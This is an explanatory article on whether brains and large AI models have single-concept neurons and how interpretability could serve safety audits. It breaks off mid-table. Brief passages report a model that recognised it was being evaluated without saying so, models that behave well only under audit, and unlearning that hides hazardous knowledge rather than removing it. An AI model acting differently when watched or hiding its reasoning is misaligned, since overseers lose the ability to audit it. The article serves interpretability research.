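# Single-concept units in large AI models: whether to expect them and whether safety auditors should want them

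## What is a single-concept unit, and what would an auditor use one for?

A single-concept unit is one element of a neural network whose activity stands for one recognisable thing, such as a person, a place or a kind of deception. The unit is a nerve cell if the network is a brain, or a small piece of arithmetic if it is an AI model. Neuroscientists and AI researchers both call it a neuron. Its activity at any moment is a single number. If that number is high whenever the Eiffel Tower comes up and low otherwise, the neuron is a single-concept unit for the Eiffel Tower.

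Neuroscientists have argued since the 1960s about whether brains contain such cells, often under the half-joking name "grandmother cells". AI researchers came to the question because nobody writes the inner workings of a large model by hand. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs are good, but doesn't label what any of the numbers represent. A safety auditor, whose job is to find dangerous knowledge, hidden aims or unwanted behaviour in a model, can question it and watch how it behaves. But a model may behave well during an audit and badly elsewhere, so auditors would also like to examine its inner workings, which would be much easier if each neuron stood for one thing.

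### Three codes for ten units

The simplest way to represent a set of items with ten units that are each either on or off is to give every item its own unit, which makes room for ten items. In this scheme, called a localist code, each unit stands for one concept, and an observer can read it without looking at the others. *Sparse coding in the primate cortex* (Földiák, 2002) compares the scheme to a computer keyboard, where each key (leaving out Shift and Control) has its own character.

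If each item instead switches on three of the ten units, the units can represent 120 items (10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered picks, divided by the six possible orders of each set of three). A code is sparse if only a small share of its units is on at once, though three in ten is a large share by the standards of real networks. If any pattern can stand for an item, each unit doubles the number of patterns, so ten units can represent 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024, items. About half the units are then on at a time, and the code is dense. Földiák's example is ASCII, the binary code computers use to store characters.

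The three-unit code and the any-pattern code are both distributed codes, also called population codes. In a distributed code, a concept is a pattern over several units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. "Sparse" describes only how many units are on, so a sparse code can be localist or distributed.

| Code | Items | Units to check for one item | If one unit stops working | If two items occur together |
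|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit on | 10 | 1 | One item disappears, nine are intact | Both are readable |
| Three units on | 120 | 3 | 36 items lose part of their pattern, but all 120 still look different | Often ambiguous |
| Any pattern | 1,024 | 10 | Items merge in pairs, leaving 512 | Unreadable |

The gap in capacity widens quickly as units are added. With a thousand units, a localist code can represent a thousand items, while a code that turns on three units per item can represent about 166 million.

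A code gets harder to read as it becomes denser. Suppose units 1, 2 and 3 stand for one item, units 4, 5 and 6 stand for another, and both items are present. The six active units contain 20 possible three-unit items, 18 of which are not there. Földiák calls these false readings "ghost" items. They are rarer in a large network with a very small share of units on, which is why a sparse code can carry several items at once, while a dense code can carry only one. Földiák and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, add that an observer of a dense code has to take the whole population into account, which a single receiving neuron cannot do for more than a few thousand neurons.

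Földiák rates dense codes as the most tolerant of damage, while the table shows a dense code losing half its capacity when it loses one unit. They differ because the table assumes that every pattern is in use, whereas a real dense code uses a tiny part of the available patterns, which leaves room for errors. Ten units that had to store only two items, as all-on and all-off, would survive wrong values in any four units. A localist code can also be protected by copying its units. Földiák calculates that two copies of a unit that works 99% of the time give 99.99% reliability if they fail independently. With two copies of each unit, ten units would hold five items.

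Localist codes have another drawback, which affects whether a trained network would ever develop one. When items share no units, nothing learned about one carries over to another, so a network that has learned to run from one tiger would have to learn again for the next. Földiák regards sparse codes as a good compromise here. *Questioning the role of sparse coding in the brain* argues against this view, saying that neuroscientists have come close to a consensus that sparse coding has only benefits, but that its weaker generalisation is an especially serious drawback.

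### One meaning per neuron, or one neuron per concept

The ten units could each stand for one property: bird, fish, mammal, red, brown, blue, small, large, tame or wild. A robin would then switch on "bird", "red" and "small". An observer who knew the labels could read any unit alone, even though no unit stands for robins. If the patterns were instead assigned at random, a robin might be units 2, 5 and 9. The number of items and the share of units on would be the same as before, but no single unit would mean anything. Földiák makes the general point that what a code's components stand for matters more than how sparse the code is.

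The robin network shows the difference between two claims that people often confuse. "One meaning per neuron" means that each neuron stands for one thing, while "one neuron per concept" means that each concept has a single neuron that represents it. The robin network satisfies the first claim but fails the second for robins, because it represents them with three single-meaning neurons. Duplicate neurons have a similar effect. As Foldiak and Endres note, a localist code may use several neurons for the same item, so long as none of them serves another. The reverse is also possible, since a network could keep everything about Paris in one neuron that is also active for baseball.

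Something like the robin case occurs in real language models. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so the fact is still readable even though it has no neuron of its own.

Both claims also depend on how finely one divides concepts. The "bird" neuron is a single-concept unit for birds but not for robins. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) describes image models in which a small network has one neuron for many kinds of car and a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars. The person counting partly chooses whether the small network's neuron has one meaning or several, and that choice affects any percentage of "single-meaning" neurons.

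A neuron is a good candidate for a single-concept unit if it is selective, meaning it responds to few things, and invariant, meaning it responds steadily to different presentations of the same thing. A neuron that is active only for one photograph of a dog is extremely selective but not invariant, so it represents that photograph rather than dogs. One that is active for every picture of every animal is highly invariant, but it responds to too many things to be a good indicator of dogs. The "concept cells" that researchers have recorded in the human brain attracted attention because they are both highly selective and highly invariant, responding to one person across different pictures and often to the person's written name.

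Selectivity is hard to establish because an experimenter can test only a limited number of stimuli. A neuron that responded to one picture in a hundred may respond to many things outside that set, and Földiák warns against treating such recordings as conclusive. Selectivity also differs from sparseness. If all ten units in a network were active only for dogs, each would be highly selective, but the network's response to a dog would not be sparse because every unit would be active.

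### The parts of a language model

Today's large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The model is a stack of layers, each of which reads from the residual stream and adds something to it. Within each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward block, or MLP (for "multilayer perceptron"), works on each token separately. The hidden units of the MLP are the MLP neurons, and "neuron" in a language model means one of these unless stated otherwise.

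An MLP neuron reads the residual stream and computes one number from it, its activation. It then adds that number times a fixed vector (a list of numbers as long as the residual stream) back to the stream, as Shone and Dunlap explain in the companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). Leaving attention aside, the effect of a block is:

new stream = old stream + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

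The activations a₁, a₂, … change with every token, while the vectors w₁, w₂, … stay fixed after training. In many models an activation can be negative, and the neuron then subtracts its vector. Cammarata therefore counts the two signs, or "poles", of a neuron separately.

So we can look for a neuron's meaning in what makes it active or in what it adds, and the two can give different answers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that adds the token "John" both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and when it concerns who wrote the last of the four Gospels. Someone looking only at the inputs would see two unrelated topics and miss that the neuron adds the same name for both.

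Ablation is the standard way to test what a neuron does. A researcher switches the neuron off by setting its activation to zero, then sees what changes. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* describes an early example from an image-generating network, in which researchers switched off twenty units associated with trees and more than half of the tree pixels disappeared from the output.

Researchers call a neuron monosemantic if it has one meaning and polysemantic if it has several apparently unrelated ones. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a neuron that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Because of neurons like this, researchers adopted the more flexible notion of a feature, which is a property of the input that the network represents either in one neuron or as a direction across many.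 In *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), Kowalska and Kwaśnicka use the term circuit for a small set of connected features that together perform a task.

Superposition is the best-known explanation of polysemantic neurons. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that the two are different. Neurons can be polysemantic even when no directions overlap. With two neurons and two features, for example, one feature might raise both neurons equally, while the other raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount. Each neuron then responds to both features, though the features' directions are at right angles and two dimensions are enough for both.

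A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. Bricken and colleagues used one to extract many readable features from a one-layer transformer. The single-concept units are therefore in the second network, and the model's own neurons are unchanged.

### What an auditor might ask of a unit

An auditor could put a single-concept unit to four uses, and they demand very different things of it.

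The least demanding use is to detect a thought that the model represents but does not put into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes cases, found before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, where the model believed it was being evaluated and did not say so. The method used to find them translates activations into English sentences. A neuron for "this is a test" would have provided the same information in one number. It would need invariance, to avoid missing tests with unfamiliar wording, and selectivity, to avoid false alarms. It would not need to be the only such neuron, since others with the same meaning would not hinder the auditor.

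To explain an output, an auditor needs to know more than which neurons were active, because a neuron can be active during a behaviour without causing it. When OpenAI researchers used sparse autoencoder features to compare two versions of a model, the features whose activity differed most were not necessarily the ones causing the behaviour they were studying. The auditor therefore has to intervene, by ablating a neuron or turning it up, and has to find most of the neurons that contribute, because one neuron with a real effect may explain only a small part of the output.

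To remove an ability, an auditor would want both of the claims above to hold. If each neuron has only one meaning, switching off a neuron for nerve agents would not also damage the model's Korean. The removal would be complete if each concept also had only one neuron. When many neurons share an ability, some of it is likely to survive, as with the trees. It is also difficult to check from outside whether an ability is completely gone. Shone and Dunlap tested published methods for making models "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and found that most of them appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

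The last task is to show that something is absent, for example that a model has no tendency to deceive its users. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) treats this as a central reason to care about how networks store features. It suggests that confidence that a model will never deliberately deceive would plausibly require a way to enumerate all of its features. If each feature had its own neuron, the auditor could check the neurons one by one. Under superposition this doesn't work, because the neurons don't correspond one-to-one with the features.

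Showing that something is absent has the strictest requirements because it is a claim about everything in the model. Detection needs only one good neuron, however obscure the others are, but any obscure neuron could represent the thing an auditor wants to rule out. A neuron that stayed silent throughout the tests might also become active on an input that nobody tried. Even a complete set of labels might not be enough. The robin network represents robins without a robin neuron, and a model might similarly have neurons for what the user believes, for what is false and for what would please the user, each with one harmless meaning, and deceive by using them together. To rule that out by reading labels, an auditor would need one neuron per concept, at least for the concept of deception, and would need to know that the model had no other route to the same behaviour.

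Whether to expect single-concept units in large models and whether to want them are separate questions. The first is about what training produces when developers don't aim for such units, and evidence from brains, theory and the neurons of existing models bears on it. The second depends on how much capability developers would give up to get them and how much audits would improve. Ordinary training could produce units that are of little use for the harder auditing tasks, or it could fail to produce them even though they would be worth the lost capability.

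## Do neurons in the human brain stand for single concepts?

Researchers broadly agree that the human brain contains concept cells, which respond to one person or place out of the hundred or so shown in an experiment. They disagree about how these cells would respond to the thousands of other things a patient knows, and about how much of the brain works this way.

### Recording one cell at a time

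Recording from a single human neuron requires a wire inside the brain, so nearly all the data come from people with epilepsy that drugs do not control. Surgeons implant thin electrodes for about a week to find where the seizures begin, and microwires at the tips pick up the electrical pulses, or spikes, of nearby cells. Surgeons choose the sites solely for medical reasons, and often choose the medial temporal lobe, a region on the inner side of the brain that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala and that people need to form new memories of events. Software sorts the spikes by shape into "units". A single unit is probably one cell, while a multi-unit is a few cells whose spikes the software cannot separate.

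Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, studied eight such patients over 21 sessions. They first showed a patient about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, six times each, and noted which units responded to which pictures. They then showed three to eight different views of each subject that had produced a response. A response counted only if firing rose more than five standard deviations above its resting average, with at least two spikes. This strict threshold excludes weaker responses.

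Of the 993 units they recorded, 132 responded to at least one picture, and on average those units responded to only 2.8% of the pictures. The team called 51 of the 132, or about 5% of all recorded units, invariant because their firing separated the views of one person or thing from the other pictures better than it separated any of 99 random groups of pictures from the rest. One or two of the 132 would have passed this test by chance. Eight units, fewer than 1% of those recorded, responded both to an individual and to that individual's written name.

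The best-known unit fired about five spikes for pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself and was almost silent for most other pictures, including those of her with Brad Pitt. Another unit, in a different patient, responded to photos of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, photos of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name. A multi-unit in the hippocampus responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had mistaken the temple for the Opera House, so the activity matched the patient's belief about the building.

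The team could not tell from six showings per picture whether a cell responds equally to every picture of its person. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, showed each picture thirty times. For each person, they presented three pictures, the written name and the name in a synthetic voice. Out of 450 units in six patients, 35 responded, to a total of 47 identities. The responses were nearly binary, with a unit firing close to either its maximum or its resting level. A decoder could work out from the number of spikes which picture of the person the patient was looking at for only 7 of the 35 units. Names triggered responses less reliably than pictures did, and only 28% of the identities drew responses to pictures, text and speech alike. Seven of the 35 units responded to more than one identity, including one that responded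 to three television celebrities.

*Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (Niediek, Reber and colleagues, November 2026) reports a larger set of recordings, from 1,415 units in 17 patients over an evening and the following night. The researchers chose up to twelve pictures that had triggered a response in at least one unit that morning, built a simple story from them and had the patient learn it. In the evening or the next morning, 339 units responded to at least one picture. Of these, 314 responded to exactly one, and 86 of the 314 also responded to the matching written name. Responding to only one of at most twelve pictures is a much easier test to pass than responding to only one of a hundred.

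The same experiment gives good evidence that the cells track more than what the patient sees. While patients recalled the story aloud, cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more in the five seconds before the picture they responded to appeared on the screen than before other pictures appeared. At that point, the patient could only have been remembering it.

### From one picture in a hundred to one concept in the world

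A common estimate is that an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 different objects. If a cell responds to one of a hundred pictures shown in an experiment, it might respond to 1% of all the objects the person recognises (100 to 300), or only to the one in that picture.

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, tried to estimate the true figure. They defined sparseness, a, as the share of all known things to which a cell responds. Averaged over all cells and all things, this equals the share of cells that respond to one thing, so it also measures how sparse the code is. If every value of a is equally likely to begin with, and a cell responds to r out of S pictures, then:

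probability of a ∝ aʳ × (1 − a)ˢ⁻ʳ

For one response in a hundred, this curve peaks at 1% but is very wide, so one cell gives only a rough estimate. The team therefore combined data from 1,425 units across 34 sessions. Their best estimate was 0.54%, with the true value most likely between 0.2% and 1%.

A cell with a sparseness of 0.54% would respond to 54 objects out of 10,000, or 162 out of 30,000. Waydo and colleagues round this to between 50 and 150. Assuming the medial temporal lobes hold about a billion neurons, they also calculate that a typical picture activates about five million of them, which is far from one neuron per concept.

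Yet a cell of this kind would usually look like a single-concept cell in the laboratory. An average session had 88 pictures. A cell that responds to 0.54% of pictures has a 62% chance of responding to none of the 88, a 30% chance of responding to exactly one and an 8% chance of responding to more. So of the cells that respond at all, nearly four in five would respond to just one picture, even though each stands for dozens of things.

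Waydo and colleagues regard 0.54% as an upper bound because most neurons near an electrode stay silent for a whole session and are not counted. The pictures also showed things the patients knew well, and familiar things may activate more cells than unfamiliar ones. Waydo and colleagues also consider the possibility that the cells signal that something is recent or familiar. In that case, a cell might respond to only one or a few of the perhaps hundreds of things this memory system is tracking at the time.

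Their calculation assumes that all the cells have the same sparseness. That assumption predicts about 16 responding units per session, but they found about 8. Magyar and Collins (2014) examined this weakness in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, published in *Physical Review E* in 2015, by reanalysing the responses of 1,194 hippocampal units to an average of 97 pictures. No single sparseness value fit well, because too many units responded to no pictures and too many responded to several. The best single value, 0.26%, would have produced about 235 units that responded to exactly one picture and about two that responded to exactly three, but the actual counts were 113 and 17.

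A model with two groups of cells fits the hippocampal data very well. In this model, about 7% of the cells respond to 2.6% of pictures, and the other 93% respond to 0.1%. The more responsive 7% account for nearly all the units that respond to several pictures, so published examples overrepresent them. The two groups need not be different types of cell. Magyar and Collins suggest that a cell that rarely responds to famous faces might often respond to tunes. Their model also fits data from the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, but it fits poorly in the parahippocampal cortex, where many cells respond to places.

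The table shows how many concepts each estimate implies per cell, if a picture activates only one concept at a time.

| Estimate | Sparseness | 10,000 known concepts | 30,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waydo and colleagues, all cells alike | 0.54% | 54 | 162 | 5,400 |
| Magyar and Collins, busy 7% | 2.6% | 260 | 780 | 26,000 |
| Same model, quiet 93% | 0.1% | 10 | 30 | 1,000 |
| Quiet cells, corrected for multi-units | 0.06% | 6 | 18 | 600 |

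The last column is there because Magyar and Collins think 30,000 is much too low. Adults know tens of thousands of words, and people can remember thousands of pictures they saw in a single day, so the true number of stored concepts and memories may be in the hundreds of thousands or millions.

A picture may also bring several concepts to mind, which changes the sum. A photograph of Aniston might activate her name, her television series and a particular evening spent watching it. Magyar and Collins therefore write:

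sparseness = (concepts active at once × concepts per cell) ÷ total concepts

At a sparseness of 0.06%, the quiet cells could stand for one concept each if there were 10,000 concepts and every picture activated six of them. With a million concepts, every picture would have to activate 600, and Magyar and Collins conclude that even 0.06% is too high for a localist code. The arithmetic makes single-concept cells very unlikely among the busy minority. For the quiet majority, the answer depends on how many concepts there are and how many each picture activates, and nobody has measured either well. A direct test would require recording each cell's response to thousands of different things.

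### Evidence for wider tuning

Other recordings found much less selective cells. In *Distributed Representation of Visual Objects by Single Neurons in the Human Brain*, Valdez, Papesh and colleagues (2015) suspected that repeated showings make neurons more selective, so they had patients look at objects in a single, more natural session. Across 432 neurons in the hippocampus and amygdala, a neuron encoded 26% of the objects on average, nearly fifty times the estimate of Waydo and colleagues. In the hippocampus, 28% of neurons encoded several objects and 18% encoded only one, compared with 30% and 19% in the amygdala.

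Part of this gap probably comes from what counts as a response. When Waydo and colleagues lowered their threshold from five standard deviations to three, their estimate more than doubled, to 1.2%. Magyar and Collins point out that some measures of sparseness have no threshold and give values of 30% to 40%, because they pick up small differences in firing between many pictures. A neuron can fire strongly for one person and still fire a little more for chairs than for dogs. It looks like a concept cell if only strong responses are counted, but like part of a distributed code if every difference is included. Which description is right for the brain depends on what downstream cells use, and these recordings do not show that.

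Memory experiments point to a middle position. In 2014 John Wixted and colleagues had nine patients study a list of words and then distinguish them from new ones. Only a small share of hippocampal neurons responded strongly to each studied word, and each neuron responded strongly to only a small share of the words. The researchers took this as support for a sparse distributed code, in which a memory involves few neurons but each neuron takes part in several memories. Waydo and colleagues inferred something similar from pictures, although concept cells are often cited as evidence for the opposite view.

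A neuron's apparent meaning can also depend on the task. Thomas Donoghue and colleagues (2023) recorded the same neurons in five patients during a picture-memory task and a navigation task. Some neurons had the same role in both. Others responded to pictures in the memory task and to an item's position in a sequence in the navigation task. An experimenter who had run only the memory task would have given these cells an accurate but incomplete label.

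However, a cell may respond to a second picture without having a second meaning. In *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations* (2021), Bausch, Niediek and colleagues asked twelve patients to compare pictures. Of 61 concept neurons, 33 responded, after a delay, to pictures of other things, but only when the task required comparing them with the neuron's own concept. The simplest explanation is that the patient was thinking of that concept at the time.

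Learning can give a neuron a lasting second response. In *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain* (2015), Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried taught patients to pair people with landmarks. Six of the ten visually responsive units they found in the hippocampus came to code the pair. In about half the cases the new response was as fast as the old one, which suggests that the cell's tuning had changed. If the new picture had only reminded the patient of the old one, the response should have come later.

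Such learning may explain why some neurons respond to odd combinations of things. The Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, who acted with Aniston in *Friends*. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, a review by Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) in *Acta Physiologica*, shows a hippocampal neuron that responded to the inside and outside of an aeroplane and to Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the film *Airplane!*. These cells respond to more than one concept, but the concepts are related through the patient's own experience.

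Researchers also disagree about whether the cells stand for a person or for an event in which the person appeared. In a test described in Lab Manager's *Possible foundations of human intelligence observed for the first time*, nine patients learned two stories that placed the same person in different settings, and the neurons responded to the person in the same way in both. In *Evidence of a completely different coding of memories in humans*, Quian Quiroga proposes that one group of cells stands for the person on every occasion, while other groups stand for the places and things associated with each occasion. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, likewise report that separate groups of neurons work together when people remember an item in its context.

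However, some recent work describes "index" neurons that are active for one whole episode. *On the origin of memory neurons in the human hippocampus* (2025) tries to reconcile these with concept neurons by suggesting that a cell starts as an index neuron and becomes a concept neuron as memories with a shared element overlap. Arruda and Quian Quiroga doubt that index neurons exist in humans, because the experiments compared learning and recall on a single trial, and a patient who thought of the same person both times would have produced the same result.

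### Do the cells follow the person or the face?

Photographs of one person tend to look alike, so a neuron tuned to a certain hairline and jaw could be mistaken for one that stands for a particular actress. Neurons in visual areas of the cortex do code faces by their features. Each responds to many faces, and its firing rises or falls gradually with some combination of features, so identifying a person requires combining the activity of many neurons.

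*Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* compares this code with the one in the medial temporal lobe. It places pictures in a "feature space", where pictures with similar visual features lie close together. Visual neurons code axes of this space, so a neuron's firing changes steadily as pictures move along one axis. Neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus instead respond to any picture within a particular region of the space.

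In *A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human amygdala*, Cao, Brunner and colleagues (2025) found such regions for everyday objects, using 3,173 neurons and four experiments. The result also held for new pictures. Earlier recordings with faces had similarly shown that some neurons responded to faces from one region, whether or not the faces were familiar or belonged to the same person. The researchers see these neurons as a bridge between visual neurons and concept cells, because they are selective but still depend on appearance. If a neuron's region happened to contain one familiar face, the neuron would look like a concept cell.

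Arruda and Quian Quiroga reject this reading of the face recordings, though Quian Quiroga has a stake as a discoverer of concept cells. They object that the patients saw each face only once and that the threshold for a response was just two standard deviations, so many responses could be false positives. The regions also have irregular shapes, with weak responses inside and strong ones outside. And the neurons that responded to single identities did so after about 438 milliseconds, which is late for visual recognition and more typical of memory. Their own example is a neuron that responded to the actor Mr. T, to his written name and to Dolph Lundgren, who looks nothing like him, but not to Sylvester Stallone. All three actors appeared in the *Rocky* films.

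The objection about false positives has some merit, since random fluctuations cross two standard deviations far more often than five. But random errors would not predict how a neuron responds to new pictures, so they cannot explain the whole result. Responses to written names are stronger evidence for concept cells, because a face and a string of letters have almost no visual features in common. However, Niediek and colleagues found that only 86 of 314 selective units responded to the name. The other 228 were selective for one particular picture, so its appearance could still explain their responses.

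A neuron might represent something other than a concept or a region of feature space, such as how memorable a picture is. *Characterization of the spatiotemporal representations of visual, semantic, and memorability features* covers 1,770 neurons in 15 patients, including some whose firing correlated with memorability. Such a neuron could easily seem to stand for whichever celebrity was the most memorable in the picture set.

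### What would count as a grandmother cell?

*How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* traces the idea of grandmother cells to the neuroscientists Jerome Lettvin, who used one's grandmother as his example, and Jerzy Konorski, who wrote of "gnostic" cells. Konorski allowed for small groups of cells as well as single ones, so people who use the term may be defending different claims.

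In 2005, Quian Quiroga and colleagues gave three reasons for not claiming that each unit they recorded stood for a single concept. Some units responded to more than one person. The researchers could test only a tiny part of what a patient knows. And they needed no more than half an hour to find pictures that activated the units, which would be surprising if each unit responded to only one concept.

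In the hippocampal data that Magyar and Collins used, 175 of 1,194 units responded to at least one of 97 pictures. If each unit stood for exactly one of 10,000 equally likely objects, only about 12 would have responded, or about 19 if two-thirds of the units were really pairs of cells. The experimenters did choose pictures that patients were likely to know, and more cells may stand for familiar things, so the comparison overstates the discrepancy. But only a very strong preference for celebrities and relatives would close a gap of that size.

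Popular accounts have overstated how selective these neurons are. Hospital del Mar's *The way we remember is the basis of human intelligence* (2026), a press release about two decades of this research, quotes Quian Quiroga describing concept neurons as cells that "respond only to one specific concept". The seven of 35 units that responded to several identities do not fit that description.

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers made the most thorough case for the label "grandmother cell" in his 2009 paper *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells*. He argued that critics had confused what a cell responds to with what it stands for. In some localist models of reading, the unit for "dog" also becomes slightly active for similar words such as "dot", but it still stands only for "dog". By the same argument, a neuron that responds to several people could still stand for just one of them, and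 the label would still apply if many cells stood for the same person.

David Plaut and James McClelland replied in 2010 that Bowers had taken too narrow a view of distributed codes, which can be sparse and can contain very selective units. They also thought his own theory had a deeper problem in specifying what a localist unit means. A unit could stand for dogs in general, one particular dog or that dog as a puppy, and it is hard to find a rule for which of these should have its own unit.

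Quian Quiroga and Gabriel Kreiman raised a different objection, that in real data localist and distributed codes are points on one scale, so measuring sparseness makes more sense than arguing over labels. Bowers answered both in the same year. He argued that "grandmother cell" should mean a localist unit, and that on this definition the recordings were compatible with grandmother cells and inconsistent with the densely distributed codes that many network models learn.

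The definitions lead to different predictions. If a neuron stands for one person and only reacts to similar people, it should respond most strongly to the person it stands for. Some neurons respond this way. *An extension of the localist representation theory*, which argues that grandmother cells are common in the brain, cites a neuron that fired for pictures of Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name, and fired more weakly for Whoopi Goldberg.

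But this doesn't seem to be the usual pattern. Rey and colleagues examined 37 units that each responded to several pictures, mostly of different but associated people or things. The strength of the response differed reliably in only 14% of the 208 pairs of pictures. For most pairs, nobody could tell from the unit's activity which of the two pictures the patient was looking at.

A defender of grandmother cells could say that such a neuron stands for something the two pictures share. Magyar and Collins raise the possibility that the Aniston neuron stands for the memory of a show she was in. Arruda and Quian Quiroga reply that it did not stand for the series, because it did not respond to the rest of the *Friends* cast. It could still have stood for one scene or one evening. This defence is hard to test because almost any two pictures have something in common.

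Magyar and Collins suggest a description that avoids the choice between localist codes and codes built from features. They borrow the term "chunk assembly" for a small group of cells that is active for one concept. No cell in the group stands for a part or property of that concept, and each cell may belong to several groups. This resembles the version of the ten-unit code in which an arbitrary set of units (2, 5 and 9) represents a robin.

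In the brain, the overlap between the cells that respond to two things seems to depend on how closely the things are related. Rey and colleagues estimate that two pictures of the same person activate about 80% of the same cells, while a picture and the written name activate about 40% of the same cells. The overlap is about 4% for two closely associated people, such as Bill and Hillary Clinton, and less than 1% for two unrelated people.

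A code like this is still easy to read. Suppose each cell stands for 54 out of 10,000 objects and the cells' sets are unrelated. One active cell then leaves 54 candidates, and a second leaves the right object and, on average, 0.3 wrong ones. Quian Quiroga and colleagues likewise wrote in 2005 that a very small number of neurons would be enough to identify a person. In real brains, the same cell can respond to people who are associated with each other, so distinguishing Aniston from Kudrow would take a few more cells than distinguishing Aniston from the Eiffel Tower.

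### The medial temporal lobe and the rest of the cortex

All of this concerns one region, and Arruda and Quian Quiroga do not think the rest of the brain works the same way. In their view, concept cells serve memory for events, in which anything may become linked with anything else. General knowledge depends instead on the neocortex, the brain's large outer sheet, which holds it in a more distributed and hierarchical form, with apples and bananas grouped as fruit, and fruit as food.

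The cells differ in what they respond to. The review shows a parahippocampal neuron that responded to a house, the Tower of Pisa, the Golden Gate Bridge and the Eiffel Tower. It also responded to a horse running on grass, perhaps because the picture was an outdoor scene. A neuron in the fusiform gyrus, a visual area, responded to faces in general. Neurons that respond to scenes cluster in the parahippocampal cortex, whereas neighbouring neurons in the hippocampus usually respond to unrelated things.

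Niediek and colleagues' counts fit this contrast. The written name also drew responses from 40 of the 93 selective units in the amygdala and 31 of the 98 in the hippocampus, but only 15 of the 123 in the parahippocampal cortex.

Evidence from brain damage suggests that the brain stores concepts outside the medial temporal lobe, where concept cells are found. In the 1950s a surgeon removed much of this region from both sides of the brain of a patient known as H.M. to treat his epilepsy. H.M. could no longer form new memories of events, but he did about as well as other people on tests of perception and general knowledge. By contrast, people with semantic dementia, whose damage is mainly in the anterior (front) temporal lobe, gradually lose their knowledge of what things are while their memory for events holds up fairly well. Arruda and Quian Quiroga accordingly describe concept cells as pointers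 to details stored in the neocortex. A 2024 study from the University of Bonn supports the role of concept cells in memory. The activity of concept cells and location cells predicted whether patients would form a memory, but the activity of the other neurons, which made up more than 90% of those in the regions studied, did not.

The boundary may be less sharp than the review suggests. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute, has described concept cells as found only in the human medial temporal lobe. But in an abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's March 2026 meeting, a team reports concept cells in the temporal pole, the tip of the anterior temporal lobe. These cells responded sooner than those in the hippocampus, and the team takes them to be the neuronal basis of general knowledge. The team also found concept cells in the posterior cingulate cortex, further back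 in the brain, which responded later. Surgeons place electrodes to find seizures, so few researchers have recorded single neurons in the anterior temporal lobe. This lack of recordings is part of the reason concept cells appear to be absent from much of the neocortex.

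## Why might a trained network mix several concepts in one neuron?

Nobody has a complete list of what a brain or a large language model represents, so it is hard to work out from either one why a neuron would have several meanings. Researchers have instead studied toy models, which are small networks trained on artificial data. Because the researchers choose the features in the data, they can see exactly where the network stores each one. Much of this work concerns superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

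### Squeezing many features into few dimensions

The network in *Toy Models of Superposition* has to squeeze n features into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then recover them. The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each feature is zero with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W turns x into the shorter list Wx, and each column of W is the direction that stands for one feature. The network then reconstructs the input as:

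x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The product WᵀW holds the overlap between every pair of features, which is zero for two directions at right angles. The bias b is a fixed number added to each output, and ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the total error:

loss = sum over all features of Iᵢ × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Here Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, or how much an error in that feature increases the loss. In a language model, an important feature would be one that helps a lot in predicting text.

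Storing one more feature lowers the loss, but if its direction overlaps with those of other features, each feature adds false signals to the readings of the others. Without the ReLU, this interference always raises the loss by at least as much as storing the extra feature lowers it. The lowest-loss network with m dimensions therefore uses one for each of the m most important features and drops the rest.

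The ReLU makes it easier for features to share a dimension because it sets negative false signals to zero. Suppose two features share one dimension, with one pointing up and the other down. When only the first is active, its reading is 1 and the second's is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, so both readings are correct. The readings are wrong only when both features are active, because the two signals then cancel.

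The researchers trained such networks to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When features were zero 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposite pairs. When they were zero 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

### The pentagon, worked through

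The five features are labelled A to E in order around the pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and all other pairs are 144 degrees apart. For directions of length 1, the overlap is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the other pairs. A bias of −0.31 is just enough to cancel the false signal from one neighbour.

| Active features | Stage | A | B | C | D | E |
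|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
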